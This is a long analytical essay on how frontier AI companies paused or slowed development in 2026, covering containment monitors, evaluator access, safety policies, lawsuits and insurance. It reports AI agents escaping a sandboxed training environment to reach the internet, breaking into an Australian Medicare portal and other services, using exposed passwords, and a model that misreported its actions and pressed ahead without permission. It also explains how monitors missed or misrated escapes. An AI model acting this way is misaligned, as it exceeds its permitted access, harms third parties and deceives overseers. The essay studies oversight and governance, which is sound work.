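OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for finishing tasks, often with real tools. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, with no restart date, while staff trained and tested at a smaller scale.

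OpenAI spent the time separating risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and extending its automatic monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

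Anthropic did not join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had always been the more cautious of the two in public.

### Eleven days in September

The second, wider pause came after a model in training reached a public chatbot service on the real internet on 20 September. The model was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had approved the training assuming that the model could not get out and that monitors would catch it if it did. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that run and later decided to stop all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It would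 restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for others. It also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet.

The monitors detected the escape after about 15 minutes, and an employee began looking at it three minutes later. But the run went on for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only a month earlier. The company says its system rated some escapes as less serious than they were, and reviewers sometimes assumed that an agent had not escaped because it failed to find the information it was looking for. The rule covers serious alerts, so it does little when those alerts are rated as minor. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a research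 job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, so the remaining delay is the time people take to decide to give the order.

Training resumed on 1 October. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it had set teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing, but they found previously unknown software flaws and ways for agents to pass messages to each other. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they also found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited outside access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. On 23 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and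 Redwood Research, another safety group, said they had found several more weaknesses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

The two pauses total at most 25 days. Any complete stop was shorter, because the August pause covered only one stage of training for one group of models, and because OpenAI counts September's eleven days from the escape, although it decided on the wider pause later. Some work, including that largest run, was paused for longer. OpenAI stopped to repair its containment and resumed when it thought the repairs were good enough, without waiting for researchers to solve the underlying problem.

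Around the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and more inclined to press ahead without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and is usually hard on the companies, quoted the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and gave OpenAI credit for the decision. The decision applied only to the release, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

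OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the pauses and the cancelled release as ways of "pacing" the company's work. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a piece of work is safe enough to proceed, and reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations. So everyone who can overrule a decision to restart belongs to OpenAI or the foundation behind it.

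### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

A company can only pause its work over dangers it has noticed. On 18 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation and opened both public and private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly.

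In its announcement of 18 August, OpenAI said it was important to be transparent, and it gave the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability as the reasons for its pause. It had known about the Medicare breach for a week by then but did not mention it. There may have been an innocent reason, such as an unfinished investigation, but the victim had a stronger claim to early notice than the public did.

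The portal was one of many cases. OpenAI had published 19 of them by mid-October, most from May and June, according to Fortune. Agents had used exposed passwords or got round paywalls and other barriers, usually to finish an ordinary task. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, UA.News reports, and the review was due to continue for months.

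OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these cases and publishing what it found, since hardly anyone outside the company could have connected them. But most of them happened before the August pause. OpenAI kept training and testing as usual in May and June because it did not know the agents were misbehaving.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop training, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set precautions for each level. If Anthropic became able to train more dangerous models before it had the matching precautions, it would pause until it had them. Anthropic reasoned that this would motivate its staff to solve safety problems, because they would have to solve them to continue, and it hoped competitors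 would adopt similar rules.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 to make it more flexible. The company still tied precautions to dangerous abilities, but added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. Anthropic argued that it would then be adding little to a risk that already existed.

The larger change came in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if dangerous capabilities were discovered, and "dialed back that language" that month. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter precautions in the second group. Anthropic justified the change by saying that governments had moved slowly, that a single company could not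 achieve some of the precautions, and that if careful developers paused while careless ones went on, the careless ones would set the pace and everyone might end up less safe. It said it would still consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In 2023, whether Anthropic had to pause depended on its own models and precautions. Since February 2026 it has also depended on what competitors are doing and on how Anthropic's leaders judge the race. Even if the reasoning behind the change is right, the new promise is much weaker, because outsiders can rarely show that the company has broken it.

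Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers can build AI safely. That belief is one of his three reasons against stopping. The others are that authoritarian states must not build it first and that the benefits are great. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody. The reason about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so Amodei would have to rely on the other two.

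### METR's measurement and the threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company meets it if AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, or if the company expects it to. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each faster than the last, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company hands a growing share of its development work to AI, but says that it has not reached full self-improvement and does not consider it inevitable.

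METR spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, trying to measure this from inside Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models.

METR's report came out on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. In interviews and informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made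 them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests either that people overrate the help they get or that much of the research still has to wait for something AI cannot speed up. METR nevertheless saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it heavily. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the published text omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote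 that the material was commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who wants AI to slow down. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and only people who have seen the removed material can tell how much of the cutting it justifies.

By METR's numbers, Anthropic is close to its threshold and may have crossed it. The measured rate is about 1.9 times the old one. If AI caused only a little over half of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate, but the interval around the estimate extends well past a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both the report and the policy, thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

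Anthropic soon agreed that it had met the threshold, though on a different basis. In its stock market filing of 2 November, it had said only that it might do so soon, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). In its filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think this model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the research.

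A cautious company should declare a threshold met based on a forecast, because by the time anyone can measure a runaway speed-up, it may be too late to respond. The consequences were modest, however. Playtech lists wider monitoring of what the models do, stronger protection of computer systems and more testing for weaknesses, none of which amounts to a halt.

### Fourteen days

Amodei had already decided that precautions alone were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. He worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. By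 2026, he wrote, researchers had something to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company lets outside evaluators in, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and governments then try to reach a worldwide agreement. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take by itself. When the company filed its plans for a share offering in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also read it as a warning to investors that Anthropic would lose to competitors unless AI took over more of its research, which is the process Amodei wanted to restrain.

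On 30 November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, Anthropic went somewhat further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. It had also postponed giving its own staff full use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Staff who moved to security work in the meantime found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

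Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait doesn't apply to safety research, and the company can presumably keep using its older models for any research in the meantime.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled, and compared Amodei to someone driving towards a precipice in thick fog and offering to ease off the accelerator. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from truly dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait, repeated for each generation, would then add up to 84 days. Amodei's proposed law would give 360 to 540 days on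 the same assumption, which is at least on the scale of the year or two he thinks would help. Anthropic fairly describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version in which a developer whose model reached a certain level of capability could not advance or deploy it without first showing evidence of particular safety properties. Anthropic promised to do something close to this unilaterally in 2023, and now wants it to be a rule for everyone.

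### If one company stops and the others go on

Anthropic's policy changes rest on the familiar claim that it makes no difference if one company declines to build something, because its competitors will build it anyway. How true this is depends mostly on how far behind the competitors are.

If the leading company pauses work on a dangerous model while its nearest rival keeps building an equivalent, the pause delays the first such model by the length of the pause or of the lead, whichever is shorter. With a three-month lead, a six-week pause delays the model by six weeks, but a year-long pause delays it by only three months. A pause by the second-place company does not delay it at all. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese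 ones.

On these assumptions, short pauses by the leader work and long ones mostly don't. The stronger claim, that one company's abstention achieves *nothing*, is true only if rivals are level or nearly level, they don't slow down in response, and the danger depends only on whether somebody has such a model, not on who has it or how many companies do.

The last condition is false for accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and OpenAI could have prevented both break-ins by not running them, whatever Google or Anthropic did. If each company that trains such models has some chance of losing control of one, having one fewer company lowers the risk. The argument is stronger for misuse, because once several companies sell a model that can help with a cyberattack, an attacker who cannot get help from one will try the next.

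When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, as Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than halting work, and nobody matched OpenAI's pause in August. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new large model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

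Amodei's own theory gives some reason to doubt that a lone pause is pointless. He founded Anthropic partly to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and the others follow because recruits and customers like it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says this nearly always gets results. If one company's example can influence the others this way, it is not obvious why a pause would be an exception. The most likely reason is money, since using an evaluator or publishing a risk report helps a company recruit, while a pause would take its best product off the market. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by staying in front to set a good example, also encourages the others to race towards superintelligence.

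The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has proposed a way for the leading company to hold back without anyone else having to agree. Under his proposal, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on 10 June (Willison, 2026), the company with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. He does not want AI research to slow down; his point was that Anthropic, which did want that, had chosen the opposite course. But the companies behind could use the leader's model to catch up and then overtake it, which would advance the frontier and leave a different company to hold back. The proposal would therefore spread power more evenly, but it would slow the frontier only until other companies caught up.

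A pause can also be useful because of what people do during it. OpenAI and Anthropic both found many security flaws during their pauses, and OpenAI resumed with a different training method. But a pause may not be enough, because while repairing a network takes weeks, nobody knows how long it would take to make a model that reliably doesn't try to leave one.

In remarks that Willison quotes, Pachocki says that people will need powerful and well-aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". In its policy proposals, OpenAI has also said it will push for international ways of deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Both companies, in effect, accept the need for a way to slow or stop development and would rather not be the only ones using it.

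In June Anthropic called for a pause that companies could coordinate and verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observes that this requires a way to confirm that competitors have really stopped, an agreed measure of how fast is too fast, and someone with the authority to call a halt, none of which existed. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) is more hostile, arguing that the obstacle has always been getting rivals, especially states, to commit, rather than knowing what to do, and that a pause that worked would involve systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. Such surveillance is a real drawback of a global ban, but the objection applies much less to a handful of companies that have already agreed to let outsiders look at their training.

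### How well companies keep their promises

Most large developers have now written down the conditions under which they would stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds promises in published frameworks to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has the right precautions. METR compares the frameworks' contents but does not assess whether companies follow them.

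In 2023, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford and other universities, scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this.

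A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. The study therefore measures openness at least as much as whether companies keep their promises. Its best-scoring company later took twelve weeks to tell Australia about a break-in. Measuring openness does not make the study wrong, because a promise that nobody can check is worth less to the public, whether or not the company is keeping it.

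The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices more broadly for its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. Both sets of grades predate the events of 2026.

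To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will prepare one document for the law and another that it actually follows. Having two documents can be reasonable, since a company may want to aim higher than the legal minimum, but the state can then enforce only the less demanding one.

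### Evaluators with a desk inside

Outside evaluators are a better check than documents if they can see enough. Amodei proposes that they work inside the company much as employees do, with access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and that they report on incidents and training as well as finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they watch.

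In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. METR's study of AI research was done under a different arrangement, which had begun much earlier and let Anthropic remove anything confidential. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

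Mowshowitz calls these excellent commitments that have "not entirely survived contact with reality". He says that even well-meaning companies have trade secrets, and that full access is expensive and annoying, so evaluators get less access than employees do. The evaluators also have no power to stop anything. They can tell the public that a company has broken its own rules, but it is then up to customers, courts or governments to act. If the company can redact the evidence, the public may get the warning without enough evidence to judge it, as happened with METR's report in November.

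Evaluators also depend on employees, who know which records matter and which experiments went badly. That is why a dispute at OpenAI attracted so much attention. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

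The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The two accounts disagree more about motive than about events. A company can have proper rules about sensitive information, and researchers can break them while trying to tell an evaluator something it ought to know. Even if OpenAI is right about the rules, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to volunteer anything to METR's staff. A written right to speak to the embedded evaluators, with a clear list of what employees may show them, would remove much of that fear with little burden on the company.

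## What insurers, courts and investors do about AI risk

Insurers, courts, customers and investors can make an AI company lose money. The company's own evaluators can warn it of dangers but don't have that power, so people who expect markets to restrain AI are mostly counting on these outside groups. An insurer can charge more for a dangerous activity or refuse to cover it. A court can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, and customers and investors can leave. How well this works depends on how much a careless developer stands to lose.

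### The retreat from AI in ordinary policies

Insurers often make their customers safer. A business that gets a discount for installing sprinklers, for example, will usually install them. An AI insurer could similarly test a model and charge less for a safer one. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the website of the OECD's AI policy observatory, urges insurers to do something like this instead of excluding AI from coverage, as many have prepared to do.

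Business policies often cover AI unintentionally, because general liability insurance pays for injury and damage unless the policy excludes the cause, and few policies mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

In late 2025 three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes Berkley's very broad wording, which rules out claims from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anybody. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published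 optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the widest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one keeps cover for physical harm.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file an exclusion just to have it available, so that number overstates how much coverage they have withdrawn. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its own, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited. Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their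 insurer excluded AI.

Insurers fear thousands of simultaneous claims more than one big claim. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. But many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could hit them all at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can set a price. If every customer uses the same model and claims arise only when that model fails, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

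### Why refusing cover stops so little

A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. One of them, Armilla, tests a model before covering it and may turn down medical diagnosis and mental health applications, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*. People who trust markets to control AI hope for this kind of private restraint. But Bloomberg Law notes that some policies pay only when a model listed in the contract was doing the job listed for it, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. An insurer could argue that the black-box exclusion covers every frontier model.

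The amounts of cover are also tiny for a frontier developer. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

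Insurers that refuse to cover an AI developer protect their own money, but the developer can continue and carry the risk itself. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require developers to have insurance, whereas drivers must have it by law. OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after selling shares in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That is about 4,600 times the limit of Munich Re's policy.

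Exclusions put more pressure on the businesses that use AI. A hospital that loses its cover for AI errors may decide to use less AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow, cautious adoption. Or it may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim. Neither outcome restricts the training of models.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has suggested a way to use insurance to put executives' own money at risk. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance so that their leaders don't have to pay damages themselves. Sacks wrote that if a company had reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to deny this cover. That risk might well make executives take safety more seriously, but it might also make them prefer that nobody write the report, so the idea needs to be paired with a strong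 duty to report.

### The lawsuits

Most liability suits over harm from AI systems concern conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI.

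At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', go forward together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets both sides deal with shared evidence and legal questions once, but it doesn't decide who is right. Other suits have followed, including one filed in October by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, over her death. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and told her not to mention it to her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that these allegations are unproven and that OpenAI has since discontinued the model she used.

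Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument matters because in most American states the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while people harmed by a service usually have to prove carelessness. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI again asked for dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

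AI companies may also lack the legal protection that earlier internet companies had under Section 230, a 1996 law that largely frees websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics has warned that the law may be less useful to AI companies because their models help create the content. Google already faces such a claim from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, which wants more than $110 million because Google's AI search summaries described a state lawsuit against it that did not exist. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading the summaries.

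In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more attorneys general each filed a suit on 14 October, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). California followed in November with its suit over the Hugging Face attack.

Two of the requests now before judges would limit AI development. In September Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying any new models. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's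 *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the escapes and break-ins of that summer.

The nonprofits have a hard case to make. California's unfair competition law lets private groups sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. A judge would also have to decide that harm that has mostly not happened yet justifies halting five of the most valuable companies in the world. Still, if either request succeeded, a court would do what no legislature in Brussels, Washington or Sacramento has done.

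The threat of liability has probably changed some products. OpenAI has added parental controls, age prediction and more links to crisis lines, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. In February 2026 it also withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the coordinated cases, from its consumer app. The lawsuits came with a lot of bad publicity, so it's hard to tell how much the courts influenced these changes.

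The financial cost has been less damaging. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. That is a huge sum for a copyright case, but less than 1% of the cash the company now holds.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, so halving the risk is worth $50 billion a year to society.

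The firm calculates differently because it cannot pay more than it owns. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 billion gives it an expected loss of $5 billion a year, so halving the risk saves it at most $2.5 billion a year. If a safety programme that halves the risk costs $10 billion a year, everybody else would want the firm to pay for it, but its shareholders would lose money.

In general, a firm worth *V* that might cause a larger harm *H* would bear only the fraction *V*/*H* of the damage, which is 5% in the example. The real fraction is often lower, since some victims never sue and others cannot prove what caused their loss. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). "Judgment proof" is the legal term for someone too poor to pay what a court orders.

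AI developers are rich, and their growth helps a little. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading. A firm of that size would gain up to $6.5 billion a year from the same halving of the risk. But the fraction shrinks as the possible harm grows, and it is meaningless if the harm is human extinction, because there would be no court and no one to compensate. Bond prices don't reflect the risk of extinction either, since, as Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

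The example leaves out motives other than the firm's profit. The people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe too, and some of them often talk about that risk. Many shareholders also own stock in hundreds of other companies, often through index funds, and $10 trillion of harm would destroy much of the value of their investments. This gives them a good financial reason to want more safety than the firm's own profits would justify. They would need votes to get it, though, and at Anthropic the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters.

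### Compulsory insurance and charges for near misses

A government could require every frontier developer to buy insurance. If it required cover for the full $10 trillion, a fair premium for the firm in the example would be $100 billion a year. Halving the risk would cut the premium to $50 billion, which would give the firm the incentive society wants it to have.

No insurer could sell $10 trillion of cover. The world's reinsurers together have less than $1 trillion of capital, and an insurer has no way of knowing whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%. Requiring this cover by law would therefore amount to a moratorium on frontier training until somebody could show that the risk was small. People who want a moratorium might like this, but it would be more honest to propose one openly.

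Requiring $300 million of cover is feasible, but it would not correct the incentive, because a firm worth $500 billion can already pay for a loss of that size and so has a reason to avoid one. The main benefit would be that an insurer would have to examine the model before covering it. The Hindustan Times article describes the testing behind such policies as a de facto audit, and an insurer with its own money at stake may be stricter than an inspector the developer pays for a certificate.

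The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. If the firm's agents escape 20 times a year and each escape has a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning into the $10 trillion disaster, the yearly risk is about 1%. To charge the firm for that risk, a court would add $5 billion in damages for each escape, an amount the firm could pay but would badly want to avoid.

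The proposal makes the company pay while it still exists, which ordinary liability for a catastrophe cannot do. But the plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 2,000 and not 1 in 2 million. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual damage, and the actual damage from a near miss may be very small. Legislators would probably have to write a special rule.

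### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of a state-backed insurance pool for AI usually point to nuclear power. In the 1950s American insurers together offered about $60 million of cover for a nuclear plant, but an accident might cost far more. Equipment makers and electricity companies did not want to risk bankruptcy over a single accident, so the shortage of insurance held back nuclear power even though no law yet required cover.

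Congress removed the obstacle with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government money to the available private insurance and capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. Later amendments replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. Each operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $16 billion in total, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

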